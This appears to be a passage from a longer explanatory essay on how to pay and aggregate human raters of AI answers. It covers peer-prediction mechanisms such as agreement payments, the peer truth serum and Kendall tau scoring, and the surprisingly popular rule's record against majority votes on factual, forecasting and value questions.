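Raters who compare thousands of AI answers are unlikely to predict everyone else's vote each time. A simpler scheme pays a rater for giving the same answer as another rater. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) explain in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that this encourages people to report the majority answer too often.

Suppose raters flag unsafe answers and are paid when they agree. A second rater flags an answer 40% of the time when the first sees a problem with it, and 5% of the time when the first sees none. A rater who sees a problem will then match the second rater 60% of the time by not flagging the answer, but only 40% of the time by flagging it. Simple agreement payments make honesty the best choice only if raters can expect a peer to report the same judgment as theirs more often than any other.

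The peer truth serum, an earlier mechanism that Zhang and colleagues discuss, divides the payment for a match by the answer's overall frequency. In this example, raters flag about 7.7% of answers, so two matching flags pay 1/0.077, or 13, while two matching "safe" verdicts pay about 1.08. A rater who has seen a problem now expects 0.4 × 13 = 5.2 for flagging it and 0.6 × 1.08 = 0.65 for reporting "safe". This payment requires only the weaker condition that a peer is more likely to give an answer when you have reached it yourself than when you haven't.

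Zhang and colleagues propose another remedy, enforced agreement, for questions with two possible answers. The organiser decides in advance how many of each answer to count for each rater. If the target is five flags in ten and a rater flags only two, the mechanism picks three of the other eight answers at random, changes them to flags, and then pays the rater for agreement with a peer. A rater no longer benefits from giving the popular answer every time.

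Under the same weaker condition, enforced agreement also gives an honest rater at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as a dishonest one, a property called stochastic dominance. Most payment rules ensure only that honesty gives the highest pay on average, which may not be enough for a rater who must reach a certain score to keep the job.

These methods assume that the questions are interchangeable. Comparisons aren't, because someone who prefers A to B and B to C will probably prefer A to C. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, make use of this pattern in what they call a bonus-penalty payment. Suppose a rater marks the gentle biopsy answer as better than the blunt one. The organiser looks for a second rater who compared some third answer with the blunt one, and another who compared that third answer with the gentle one. If gentle really is better than blunt, the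 third answer should find it easier to beat blunt than to beat gentle. The payment is therefore

(+1 if the third answer beat blunt, −1 if it lost) − (+1 if the third answer beat gentle, −1 if it lost).

For a rater who marked blunt as better, the signs are reversed. The possible payments are 2, 0 and −2. Each rater has to judge only one pair.

### Agreement on rankings

*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) returns to simple agreement. Its mechanism has raters rank several answers, then compares two raters' rankings pair by pair. It adds one point for each pair in the same order and subtracts one for each pair in opposite orders. If one rater ranks three answers gentle, middling, blunt and another ranks them middling, gentle, blunt, they agree on two pairs and disagree on one, for a score of +1. The mechanism is named after the Kendall tau distance,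 which is the number of pairs in opposite orders.

This avoids the usual problem with agreement payments if each rater can expect a peer to agree with any honest comparison more often than not. Chen and colleagues derive that condition from three assumptions. First, before seeing the answers, nobody has a reason to expect one to be better than another. Second, raters treat answers alike apart from their quality. Third, each rater is more likely to rank two answers in their true order of quality than in the reverse order.

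With a single pair, if one rater sees the true order with probability p and a peer does so with probability q, the expected payment for honesty is

(2p − 1)(2q − 1).

If both raters are right 60% of the time, they agree 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), and the expected payment is +0.04. As long as p and q are both above one half, the two factors are positive, so honest reporting earns a positive payment on average. The raters can differ in skill if they are all trying to identify the same order.

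Under these assumptions, honest ranking also has the stochastic dominance property. The proof turns any dishonest ranking into an honest one by repeatedly swapping neighbouring answers that are in the wrong order. No swap lowers the chance of reaching any given score.

Raters could still collude, for example by always ranking the first answer on the screen highest. Chen and colleagues suggest shuffling and rephrasing the answers for each rater so that raters can't coordinate on the layout. Their method also performs less well when everyone can see something other than quality, such as an author's institution. Tone is also visible to everyone, and shuffling won't hide which biopsy answer is gentle, so raters who know that most of their peers like bluntness can still follow that preference.

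### What agreement payments do to a minority

In an invented example, 30% of raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability 0.8, and the other 70% prefer A with probability 0.2. A randomly chosen peer then prefers A with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 38%. A rater from the smaller group prefers A on this pair and receives +1 for agreeing with the peer and −1 for disagreeing. The score this rater should expect depends on what they know.

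| What the rater knows, besides preferring A | Chance that the peer also prefers A | Expected payment for reporting A | Expected payment for reporting B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about which answer is more popular or which group they are in | 53% | +0.06 | −0.06 |
| That they belong to the smaller group | 43% | −0.14 | +0.14 |
| That 38% of raters prefer A | 38% | −0.24 | +0.24 |

In the first row, as the theory assumes, the rater's own preference is the only evidence about what others like, so honesty pays slightly. In the second row, the rater knows that their taste usually differs from their peers', perhaps after months of low agreement scores. Their own preference for A is now evidence that most others prefer B, so the two factors in the formula above have opposite signs (0.6 × −0.24 = −0.14). In the third row, the rater knows the shares, and reporting B clearly pays more.

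The example describes simple agreement payments exactly, and also the Kendall tau mechanism when a rater and one random peer compare two answers. It does not refute the mechanism's guarantee, because the raters in the example violate its assumptions. Raters in the larger group who prefer A on this pair also have an incentive to conform, because they have the same 38% chance of matching a peer if they report A. If everyone knew the share of raters who prefer each answer and cared only about money, every rater would report B, and a reward model trained on those reports would learn that nobody prefers A.

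An informed minority has the same problem. Suppose a rater knows about botulism and knows that 70% of raters choose the reassuring but dangerous answer about honey. That rater expects −0.40 for reporting honestly and +0.40 for choosing the dangerous answer. Paying for agreement can therefore discourage raters from reporting both what they know and what they prefer, before anyone can tell the two apart.

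Enforced agreement fails for the rater in the second row, assuming that the smaller group's favourite appears first on the screen as often as second. A peer prefers the first answer only 43% of the time when this rater does, but 57% of the time when this rater prefers the second, which is the reverse of what the mechanism requires. The peer truth serum neither rewards nor penalises honesty in the third row if the organiser also knows the 38%, because reporting A pays 0.38/0.38 and reporting B pays 0.62/0.62, both of which equal 1. The Bayesian truth serum is similarly neutral when everyone knows the shares.

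The bonus-penalty payment can also penalise a minority. Suppose the third biopsy answer is halfway between the other two in tone. Raters who like bluntness, 70% of the total, prefer blunt to middling 65% of the time and middling to gentle 65% of the time, while the other 30% have the reverse preferences at the same rates. Overall, the middling answer beats blunt 44% of the time and gentle 56% of the time. A rater who honestly marks gentle as better than blunt then expects −0.12 − 0.12 = −0.24, but would expect 0.24 for reporting the opposite. In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen and colleagues acknowledge this danger with the example of an early adopter of new phones, who might do better to misreport when the payment depends on two late adopters who care more about price and stability.

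They consider their assumption reasonable where people widely agree on a ranking, and give judgments of how good a language model's outputs are as an example. That may be too optimistic for some of those judgments, since raters in the two datasets described at the start often disagreed about which answer was better. The disagreement could be noise, which these mechanisms tolerate, but for questions such as the right tone for an answer about a biopsy, stable differences in taste are at least as plausible.

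*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* proves that if raters are more likely to see some pair of items in the wrong order than in the right one, there are situations in which no fixed payment based only on a rater's report and a peer's report makes honesty the best choice. The theorem covers payments that treat all items alike and pay more for agreeing with a perfectly informed peer than for contradicting one. Under these payments, a rater who expects to differ from the peer will always gain by switching. The limit does not apply to the Bayesian truth serum because it also uses predictions.

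### Sushi and musicians

Researchers tested both comparison mechanisms on a dataset in which 5,000 people in Japan ranked ten kinds of sushi. For the bonus-penalty payment, they first selected 249 women aged 30 to 49 with similar regional backgrounds, to fit their assumptions better. They calculated each person's average payment over 100 random draws of items and peers, treating the recorded ranking as honest. About 76% of these women had a positive average, compared with about half when the researchers replaced everyone's choices with coin flips. The figure for all 5,000 people was 78.5%, so the result did not depend on the selection.

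About a fifth of the full group would therefore have earned nothing or lost money by being honest. Some of them may have unusual tastes, but many were probably just unlucky. Even if everyone had the same positive expected payment, chance would leave roughly one person in six at or below zero after 100 draws.

To test the Kendall tau mechanism, Chen and colleagues drew 600 samples of 25 from the sushi rankings and scored the rankings in each sample against one another. People's own rankings generally earned more than random ones, and average pay fell as the researchers scrambled a person's ranking further. But for some scores, a person was no more likely to reach them with their own ranking than with a random one. In simulated data that satisfied the assumptions, honest reporting gave a better chance of reaching every score.

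These tests don't show whether someone with unusual tastes could gain by conforming. In the main comparisons, the dishonest rater ranked at random. Further tests of the Kendall tau mechanism included a partly shuffled ranking, a reversed one and a fixed one chosen independently of the data. None used the ranking that most of the group favoured, which is the obvious choice for someone who wants to match their peers. The results also pool everyone's payments, so gains for people with common tastes can hide losses for people with rare ones.

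*Carrot and Stick* describes a payment rule that might protect people with a minority view. The rule pays people for agreeing with a friend and charges them for agreeing with a stranger. The researchers tested it on data about 1,892 users of the music site Last.fm and their friendships. Lady Gaga's listeners were a minority, at about 32% of users. When users reported honestly whether they listened to her, 76% received a positive payment, and the average payment was 0.37. Random reports earned close to zero. These figures again combine listeners and non-listeners, so they don't show how the listeners alone would have done.

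In the earlier example with answers A and B, suppose a rater's friends all belong to the rater's own group, while strangers are a random sample of everyone. A rater from the smaller group who reports A expects to earn 0.6 from the comparison with a friend and 0.24 because strangers tend to disagree, for a total of 0.84. A typical member of the minority is therefore now rewarded for honesty. But on the one pair in five where this rater prefers B, an honest report loses an expected 0.84, so the rater is now under pressure to conform to their own group. The organiser must also know which raters share tastes before paying anyone, and a company that hires raters who are strangers to one another does not start with that information.

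## How often do these methods beat a majority vote on questions with known answers?

The surprisingly popular (SP) rule may fail even if everyone reports honestly, because people reason imperfectly and may have little idea what others think. To find out how much this matters, researchers have compared the rule with majority voting on questions whose answers they could look up or wait for. The rule made far fewer errors on some kinds of question but had little or no advantage on others.

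### The original experiments

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule in four subjects.

| Subject | Respondents | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| US state capitals | 51 MIT business students, 32 Princeton students and 33 other people from MIT, in separate studies | 50 |
| General knowledge | 39 paid online workers | 80 |
| Skin lesions, benign or malignant | 25 dermatologists with an average of 10.5 years' experience | 80 |
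| Art prices, above or below $30,000 | 20 MIT graduate students and 20 art professionals, in separate studies | 90 |

The SP rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting across 490 items, where each item is one study's verdict on one question. Some questions are counted more than once, because three groups judged the same capitals and two groups judged the same artworks.

In the studies that also asked people how confident they were, the rule made 35.8% fewer errors than majority voting and 24.2% fewer than a vote weighted by confidence. It also made 22.2% fewer errors than choosing the side with the higher average confidence, but that difference could be due to chance. The paper reports 290 items for these comparisons, although the three studies it lists as measuring confidence had 210 in total.

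The largest gain the paper reports for a single subject was on state capitals, where the rule cut errors by 48%. Each statement had the same form as the Philadelphia example and named the state's largest city. That city is the capital in only 17 of the 50 states, so someone who knew nothing could get 66% right by answering "false" every time. To correct for this, the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the truth beyond chance. Kappa is zero for always answering "false" and one for a perfect record. The SP rule had the highest kappa in all seven studies, including the one with dermatologists, where biopsies had established the right answers.

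The art studies show that the SP rule can help even when nobody knows the answer outright. Most people assume that an unfamiliar work is probably cheap, because most works are. This is sensible for one person, but a majority vote counts the same assumption once for every voter. As a result, an average art professional looking at a $100,000 work had about a 30% chance of calling it expensive, while a majority of the professionals did so only about 10% of the time. People expected few votes for "expensive", so the SP rule needed only about 25% of the votes to choose that answer. This removed the bias toward low prices among both the professionals and the students.

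### Why the online workers gained least

On general knowledge questions, the rule cut errors by only 14%, although there were many to correct. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the majority was wrong on about half of them in pilot surveys. For instance, only 10% of pilot respondents correctly agreed that Japan has the world's highest life expectancy.

The predictions explain the small gain. The SP rule overturns a majority only when its share of the vote is below the average prediction of that share. If people predict that 80% will say "true", the rule can overturn a majority of up to 80%. If they predict 55%, it can overturn only a very narrow one. Among the online workers, the predicted share was between 40% and 60% on 81% of the questions, compared with 22% in the other studies, so the rule could rarely overturn the majority.

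The SP rule may have differed from the majority vote on as few as six of the 80 questions. The paper reports a p-value of 0.031 for this study, which is what its statistical test gives when two methods disagree on six questions and the same one is right every time. In that case, the majority would have been wrong on about 43 questions and the SP rule on about 37, still nearly half.

Prelec and colleagues don't establish why these predictions were so close to even. Some workers may have found the task hard and entered something near 50%, while others may have had no reason to expect a lopsided vote on obscure trivia. Either explanation would be a concern for AI feedback, since developers also hire online workers as raters and often ask them about unfamiliar subjects.

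A small study can also miss a real advantage. The researchers simulated 1,000 studies in which 30 ideal respondents answered 50 questions. The SP rule did significantly better than majority voting in only 392 of them and significantly worse in none. The simulated majorities were right 86% of the time, which left only about seven errors per study to correct. A null result from a study of this size is therefore weak evidence against the rule. Real respondents predict less accurately than simulated ones, so a real study would probably have to be larger to detect any advantage.

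### Football, elections and basketball

Several independent tests have used forecasts, where nobody can know the answer in advance. In *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games*, Lee, Danileiko and Vi (2018) recruited 100 online workers each week to predict the National Football League's 256 regular-season games. They applied the surprisingly popular (SP) rule only to workers who called themselves "extremely knowledgeable" about the league, an average of about 18 a week. In the original paper, the SP rule predicted 174 games correctly and a majority vote of the same people predicted 172.5, with ties counting as half.

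That small advantage came from a coding error. Lee, Danileiko and Vi's *Corrigendum for "Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games"* lowered the rule's total to 170, slightly below the majority's. In the corrected data, only one of the two methods was right on 80 games, the SP rule on 41 and the majority on 39. This comparison favors the rule because it counts nine tied votes as misses for the majority. The rule therefore did no better than chance when it overturned this group's majority.

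Part of the problem was that very small differences could decide the rule's choice. In one game, 22% of the group picked the Cleveland Browns to beat the Pittsburgh Steelers, while members predicted on average that 20% would, so the rule chose the Browns, and they lost. In a group of 18, one person is more than five percentage points, so a two-point gap is no evidence that anyone knew something.

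Rutchick, Ross and colleagues ran three further studies, with plans registered in advance, in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (2020). They measured what participants knew with quizzes as well as participants' own descriptions of their knowledge. The table shows how many outcomes each method predicted correctly, with ties again counting as half.

| Events | Forecasters | Majority vote | SP rule |
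|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games | All students | 116.5 | 111 |
| 216 football games | Students with the top quiz scores | 127.5 | 130 |
| 110 US election races | All online workers | 87 | 88 |
| 110 US election races | Workers who rated themselves "extremely knowledgeable" | 85 | 79 |
| 110 US election races | Workers with perfect quiz scores | 87.5 | 91 |
| 465 basketball games | Mostly members of basketball and betting forums | 306.5 | 313 |

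In the two groups without special knowledge, the SP rule got five and a half fewer games right than the majority in one and one more race right in the other. It narrowly beat the majority in the three groups that had shown their knowledge on a quiz. Together, those groups' majorities were right on 521.5 of 791 events and the SP rule on 534. The rule therefore made about 5% fewer errors, compared with 21.3% fewer in the original experiments. Rutchick and colleagues call their findings inconclusive and acknowledge that they departed from their registered plan in the basketball study.

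The rule did worst among the 32 people who considered themselves experts on politics. Overconfidence and the group's small size may both be part of the reason. Each person forecast only 25 of the 110 races, which left about seven forecasts per race.

Forecasts are a hard test for the rule because even the forecast best supported by the evidence can be wrong when there is an upset. There may also have been little hidden knowledge to recover. Forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight, based on past results or polls, beat every crowd method in all three studies.

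The conference abstract *Sailing the seas of social uncertainty* reports a more favourable but still mixed result. In the study, 1,869 students at the University of Kansas estimated how likely they and others were to take precautions against COVID-19. For mask-wearing, weighting the answers by confidence came closest to the observed behaviour, though the SP rule was also accurate.

### State capitals again

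A newer comparison returned to the kind of question on which the rule first succeeded. Zhang, Jahani and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Meta-Prediction Accuracy*, reanalysed answers about the 50 state capitals from 89 people, which Wilkening, Martinie and Howe (2022) had collected for *Hidden Experts in the Crowd*. The majority was wrong on 24 of the statements, which is worse than the 17 errors someone would make by answering "false" every time. The SP rule apparently made five errors. (The paper lists seven error counts for six rival methods, so it is not certain which count belongs to which method.)

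Zhang and colleagues also tested their own rule, which made only two errors. Each person gives a probability that the statement is true and predicts the group's average probability. The rule selects the answer whose supporters' predictions were, on average, closer to the actual figure. In the paper's example, six people give an average probability of 60%. The four who think the statement is true predict an average of 75%, while the two who think it is false predict 55%, which is closer, so the rule selects "false".

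This works if people who are right about the question are also better at predicting what others think. They were better at it for the state capitals and for 500 school-level science statements. On the science statements, the researchers' rule beat majority voting and performed about as well as the SP rule and other methods that use predictions.

### Adjusting the crowd's probability

Other methods use predictions to improve an average probability instead of choosing between answers. Palley and Soll (2019) proposed pivoting, which moves the crowd's average away from what people expected it to be. In the simplest version, if the average is 60% and people expected 70%, the organiser lowers the average by the ten-point difference, to 50%. *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* (Martinie, Wilkening and Howe, 2020) reports that pivoting beat simple averaging on a cost-estimation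 task and on sports predictions.

Martinie and colleagues instead give more weight to people whose own probability is further from the average they expect from others, since someone with unusual information should expect to differ from the rest. They tested this with 459 online workers and 500 school-level science statements. They made each method's probabilities more extreme to correct for excessive caution, then scored them from 0 to 100. Their method scored about six points higher than simple averaging and three points higher than pivoting, but was not clearly better than either on the easiest statements. On Palley and Soll's college basketball data, the methods did not differ significantly, possibly because that crowd included no experts.

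### Putting several items in order

*Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* recovers a whole ranking by breaking it into pairs and applying the SP rule to each. A journal version appeared in August 2026.

Hosseini, Mandal, Shah and Shi recruited 720 online workers and wrote 60 questions, each about how four countries rank by population, four films by box-office earnings, or four paintings by auction price. Workers gave their own top choice or full ranking, and some also predicted the most popular top choice or a ranking based on other people's answers. Each question received 20 responses in each of the six formats.

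People predict an order, not a percentage, so the researchers have to convert each prediction into a number. Suppose 40% of people rank A above B, and everyone predicts that most others will rank B above A. The researchers might count this prediction as 40% for A when it comes from someone who favours A, and as 30% for A when it comes from someone who favours B. The average prediction for A is then 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 30%, or 34%. The actual share, 40%, is higher than that, so the method puts A first.

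The choice of numbers matters, and the researchers fitted them on 15 questions whose correct rankings they already knew. Someone using the method on a new subject would therefore need at least a few questions with known answers. The fitting may also make the results look slightly better than they are, because the reported averages cover all 60 questions, including the 15 used for fitting, according to a footnote.

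Individual answers were about as inaccurate as random guesses. People picked the wrong top item around three-quarters of the time and put around three of the six pairs in the wrong order. When they gave full rankings for both their own answer and their prediction, the SP method recovered the correct order better than six standard voting rules in all three subjects. It also identified the top item more accurately for countries and films, but not for paintings. The standard rules used three times as many votes, so the SP method's advantage did not come from a larger sample.

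Detail in the predictions also improved results more than detail in the votes. Asking participants for their top choice and a predicted ranking gave better results than asking for a full ranking and a predicted top choice, and participants found the two formats about equally difficult. Later work by Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan extends the method to partial rankings, which would be necessary for longer lists.

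### Informed minorities, guessers and confident fringes

The rule has worked best on questions like the state capitals, where most people follow the same misleading clue and a minority knows why it misleads. In Scientific American's *Hive Mind*, Prelec says experts usually know what non-experts will think.

If both sides are mostly guessing, there is no hidden knowledge for the rule to detect, and it may overturn a majority by chance. The students' football forecasts seem to be an example, since individuals were right only 52.8% of the time. Requiring a larger gap between the vote and the prediction before overturning a majority would prevent some of these accidental reversals, but it would also leave some correct minorities outvoted.

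A small group that is confident and wrong is more dangerous. Prelec concedes in the same article that minorities "can be wildly off-bat". Suppose 100 people are asked whether a herbal tea cures diabetes, and ten say yes. If those ten predict that 8% will say yes and the other 90 predict 5%, the average prediction is 5.3%. The actual share is higher, at 10%, so the SP rule chooses "yes".

The result depends on how common people think the belief is, as in McCoy's example of the secret sect. If the ten believers think that 70% agree with them, the average prediction rises to 11.5% and the rule correctly chooses "no". It also chooses "no" if the believers still expect 8% but the belief is well known and the other 90 people expect 12% to hold it. The rule is therefore most likely to endorse a fringe group's belief when its members know they are unusual but outsiders underestimate their number.

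The other methods can make the same mistake. Suppose the ten believers give the cure a probability of 95% and expect the group's average to be 10%, while the other 90 give it 5% and expect 8%. The simple average is 14%. Pivoting raises it only to about 20%, but the weighting method of Martinie and colleagues raises it to about 73%, because the believers' own estimate is so far from the average they expect. The rule of Zhang and colleagues also chooses the false answer, since the believers' prediction of 10% is closer to 14%. That rule's assumption fails here because the people who are wrong predict others better.

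None of the experiments described here tested these methods on conspiracy theories or pseudo-medical claims, so they don't show how often the methods would select a false fringe belief. The dermatologists judged a medical question, but they all had medical training. The Kansas students answered questions about their behaviour, not about whether a treatment works.

For some misleading claims, a simpler method may be enough. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) had small, politically balanced groups of laypeople rate the accuracy of 207 news articles that Facebook had flagged for fact-checking. The laypeople's ratings agreed closely with professional fact-checkers' judgments. The study did not test the SP rule, but it suggests that overturning the majority on such material could do more harm than good. Before using the rule on AI feedback,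 a developer could give the same raters some questions with known answers on the same subject, and count how many of the majority answers the rule overturns are wrong.

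## What does the surprisingly popular rule return when the question is about values?

The surprisingly popular (SP) rule almost always picks a winner, even on the biopsy question, which has no correct answer. The votes for blunt and gentle add up to 100%, and so do the average predictions, so if gentle gets three percentage points more than predicted, blunt must get three fewer. There is no winner only when the votes exactly match the predictions.

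### What the winner means

In the earlier example, either 40% or 20% of raters prefer the gentle answer, and the two cases are equally likely beforehand. Because all raters treat their own taste as evidence of what others prefer, those who prefer the gentle answer predict that 33.3% of raters prefer it, and those who prefer the blunt answer predict that 28.6% prefer the gentle one.

| | If 40% prefer gentle | If 20% prefer gentle |
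|---|---|---|
| Average predicted share for gentle | 0.4 × 33.3% + 0.6 × 28.6% = 30.5% | 0.2 × 33.3% + 0.8 × 28.6% = 29.5% |
| Actual share for gentle | 40% | 20% |
| Answer the SP rule chooses | gentle | blunt |

In the 40% case, gentle wins although 60% of raters prefer blunt. Those raters made no mistake, because each correctly reported what they like. Gentle wins because more raters prefer it than people expected, which doesn't make it the right preference.

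A change in raters' expectations alone can reverse the result. If the same raters, 40% of whom prefer gentle, had thought the share could be either 40% or 60%, those who prefer gentle would predict 52% and the others 48%, for an average of 49.6%. The actual share of 40% is lower than that average, so the rule would return blunt.

A theorem in *"Truth serum" mechanisms for survey research* (Prelec, 2019) shows the same for Bayesian truth serum (BTS) scores, which reward sincere answers. In a very large group of honest respondents, each person's total score equals the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual distribution of opinion, plus a constant that is the same for everyone. In the 40% case, raters who prefer gentle gave that distribution a probability of 2/3, and the others gave it 3/7. The raters who prefer gentle therefore score higher by log((2/3)/(3/7)), or 0.44, because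 their own taste led them to a better estimate of how common each taste is.

Prelec adds that the scores also rank people by how much probability they assigned to the true answer, provided the distribution of opinion is enough to establish a single objectively true answer. He distinguishes questions whose truth is "person-dependent", such as how someone would vote in a referendum, from those whose truth is "impersonal", such as whether Philadelphia is a state capital. The organiser must separate the two kinds before using the scores to find the truth.

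### Using one's own taste as evidence

The biopsy example relies on the false consensus effect, which leads people who prefer gentle answers to expect that taste to be more common than other people do. *The "False Consensus Effect"* (Ross, Greene and House, 1977), the original study, was largely about personal choices and habits. Each of 320 Stanford undergraduates read one of four short stories ending in a choice, estimated what percentage of their peers would choose each option, and said what they would do themselves. For all four stories, students who chose an option gave higher estimates of its popularity than students who rejected it.

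The published averages are detailed enough to apply the SP rule to these choices, although the study came decades before the rule.

| Option | Share who chose it | Average estimate | Option the SP rule chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let a supermarket use a film of you in an advertisement | 66% | 69% | refuse |
| Write a term paper alone instead of in a group | 80% | 63% | write it alone |
| Pay a speeding fine instead of contesting it | 46% | 61% | contest it |
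| Vote to cut back the space programme | 40% | 43% | vote against the cut |

In the supermarket story, the rule selects the minority answer, which is to refuse. It would be odd to conclude that the students who would agree to appear in an advertisement were wrong. With 80 students per story, a three-point gap could easily be due to chance, but a larger sample would only show more reliably that students underestimated how many of their peers would refuse.

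In another study, Ross and colleagues asked 80 students about their habits, preferences, fears and expectations. The false consensus effect appeared on 32 of 34 items. It was strongest for political expectations that events would prove right or wrong, such as whether a woman would soon join the Supreme Court. Because the effect occurs with both forecasts and tastes, finding it in raters' predictions doesn't show whether they disagree about facts or values. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) reports larger effects on items that people could interpret in more ways, so the size of the effect may indicate ambiguity, but factual questions can be ambiguous too.

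Ross and colleagues considered the effect a bias. Dawes (1999), in *A message from psychologists to economists*, defends it with the example of a bag of red and blue chips. If two people each draw one chip, and one gets blue and the other red, they should give different estimates of how many chips are blue. If one draw shouldn't change an estimate, neither should a second, and by the same reasoning they would learn nothing from a sample of 100,000. Likewise, people estimating how common a reaction is should give their own as much weight as a stranger's.

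Dawes also cites evidence that the habit helps. Oregon students guessed how most Berkeley students had answered items on a personality test. Their guesses tended to be accurate when they expected the majority to agree with them, and had no accuracy when they expected it to disagree.

People may still give their own opinion more weight than Bayes' rule allows when they estimate what others think. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, asked 122 Brown University students to estimate how many people would agree with each of 40 statements. Students tended to overestimate agreement more on statements they themselves agreed with. Neither a warning about the bias nor immediate feedback on the true percentages removed this pattern. McCoy found that many of his respondents gave their own opinion too little weight, so the size of the effect probably depends on the task.

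Moderate exaggeration wouldn't change the biopsy result. If raters who prefer gentle predicted 40% and the others predicted 20%, the average prediction would be 28% when 40% of raters actually prefer gentle and 24% when 20% do. The rule would still choose gentle in the first case, because 40% is above 28%, and blunt in the second, because 20% is below 24%.

### A factual question with identical data

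Now suppose raters must say whether a herbal remedy interacts dangerously with a blood thinner. At first, they consider yes and no equally likely. If the interaction is real, 40% of raters will remember reading a warning about it. If it isn't, 20% will remember reading a false one. Each rater votes for the answer they think more likely.

A rater who remembers a warning gives the interaction a probability of 2/3, votes yes, and predicts that 33.3% of raters will vote yes. A rater who doesn't remember one gives it a probability of 3/7, votes no, and predicts that 28.6% will vote yes. If the interaction is real, 40% vote yes, more than the average prediction of 30.5%. The rule therefore correctly overturns the majority in favor of an informed minority.

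The biopsy example has the same numbers. In both cases, 40% of raters vote for the minority answer, those raters predict it will get 33.3% of the votes, and everyone else predicts 28.6%. In the drug case the minority is right about a danger, while in the biopsy case it has a different taste. A procedure that uses only votes and predictions from one question must give the same verdict in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. This is true even with unlimited raters who all answer honestly and reason perfectly. BTS scores have the same problem because the organiser calculates them from the same votes and predictions.

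The same problem arises, whatever the percentages, for any question of taste where opinion could be in one of two states and people use their own taste as evidence about which. Replacing "this taste is common" with "this answer is true" and keeping all the probabilities the same gives a factual question that produces the same votes and predictions. If one state is much likelier than the other beforehand, people may have to use a probability threshold other than 50% for voting yes for the votes to match, which the theorem of Prelec and colleagues allows.

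This argument is derived from their published model, in which a signal is whatever leads a person to vote one way or the other. Vanberg (2019), in *A short note on the rationality of the false consensus effect*, notes the same ambiguity in a similar model, where the private signal may be a person's intrinsic motivation to choose something or information about the world that makes the choice attractive. In Vanberg's example, two tourists choose between unfamiliar foods. A tourist who is drawn to one dish has reason to expect that the other tourist will be too, regardless of where the attraction comes from.

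The result resembles the earlier theorem that votes and confidences can't show which answer is true. Adding predictions solved that problem on the assumption that one answer was true, but predictions can't establish that assumption.

An organiser who can read the questions will see that one is about pharmacology and the other about tone. This is harder when the wording doesn't show the difference, as when raters are asked which of two long answers is "better".

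One way to tell the two cases apart is to give raters the missing information and ask them again. If everyone learned that the interaction was real, the 60% who voted no would change their answer, and the vote would become unanimous. If everyone learned that 40% of raters prefer gentle answers, the 60% who prefer blunt ones would still prefer them. The organiser could also measure something about the question's text, since votes and predictions don't contain that information. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025) tests ways of detecting arguments whose underlying values raters may interpret differently. Training a system to identify such arguments directly worked much better than first predicting which values each rater would see in them.

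Asking raters how confident they are is less promising, because people can be completely sure of a false belief as well as of their own taste.

### Widely shared criteria

In *Why is the surprisingly popular answer correct?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Stuart Armstrong (2017) considers applying the rule to the question "Is Picasso superior to Van Gogh?" He argues that if everyone regards this as purely subjective, nobody has any information that bears on it, and the votes reveal nothing. He is right that they reveal nothing about the painters, but they still reveal something about the crowd because, as Dawes explained, people can use their own taste to estimate how common that taste is.

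Armstrong then supposes that people widely accept a standard, such as that bluer paintings are better. The votes would then be informative again, but about whether Picasso used more blue than Van Gogh. More generally, he suggests that people would be answering whether Picasso is superior "according to widely shared aesthetic criteria". He thinks moral questions would work the same way in practice, so "Is killing wrong?" would become a question about whether killing is wrong by widely shared moral criteria.

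If raters take "Which biopsy answer is better?" to mean "Which follows the accepted standards for giving bad news?", the question has a factual answer that a minority can know. A few former nurses on the panel might know those standards while most raters guess wrongly, and the SP rule could then correctly overturn the majority. But raters who know the standards and dislike them would have no reason to change their preference. Whether there is a fact for the rule to identify therefore depends on how the question is worded.

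Armstrong's interpretation also limits what the rule could contribute to a moral argument. In a society that accepts slavery, the answer to "Is slavery wrong according to widely shared criteria?" may be no.

### If there are moral truths

Moral realists, who hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, can cite the slavery example as an objection to treating every moral minority as a value minority. The few people who condemned slavery where most accepted it were right, and on the realist view they were right in the same sense as people who know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania. If so, one of the two answers is true, and the theorem behind the SP rule may apply. *Surprising Popularity*, a 2017 post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, lists the morality of abortion among topics on which people could use the method.

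The objection is serious, and the mathematics does not rule out moral truths. But the theorem applies only if votes vary with those truths, so that more people would condemn slavery if it is wrong than if it were not.

A realist can treat the two moral answers as possibilities that respondents can't yet rule out, even if, as many realists would say, slavery could not have been right and so there is no possible world to compare with this one. Similarly, the number 91 could not have been prime (it is 7 × 13), but people who haven't worked it out can sensibly treat both answers as open, and some of them will find the factors. The realist still needs to explain how moral truth influences opinion, for example through reflection or argument. If upbringing and self-interest would produce the same votes whichever answer were true, the votes carry no information about which one is.

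Respondents would also need a shared expectation of how the votes would differ depending on the right answer. Suppose that 30% would condemn a practice if it were wrong and 10% would condemn it if it were not. The rule works if the average prediction falls between those figures. But people's predictions about moral opinion probably come from polls, news and acquaintances. If the practice is wrong but a recent protest leads people to predict 35%, the actual 30% is lower than predicted, and the rule returns "acceptable". Researchers can check whether predictions about state capitals fell in a useful range by looking up the answers, but nobody has an answer key for moral questions.

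The rule can select a minority view that realists would consider badly wrong, such as approval of a cruel practice, if more people hold that view than the crowd expects. It can select a false fringe belief in the same way.

*Surprising Popularity* also raises the concern that people who are paid for predicting opinion well will look for the truth only if that is the easiest way to coordinate with one another. It may well be the easiest way when the question is about a state capital, but on abortion it is probably easier to follow a party or a church.

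### Has anyone tried it?

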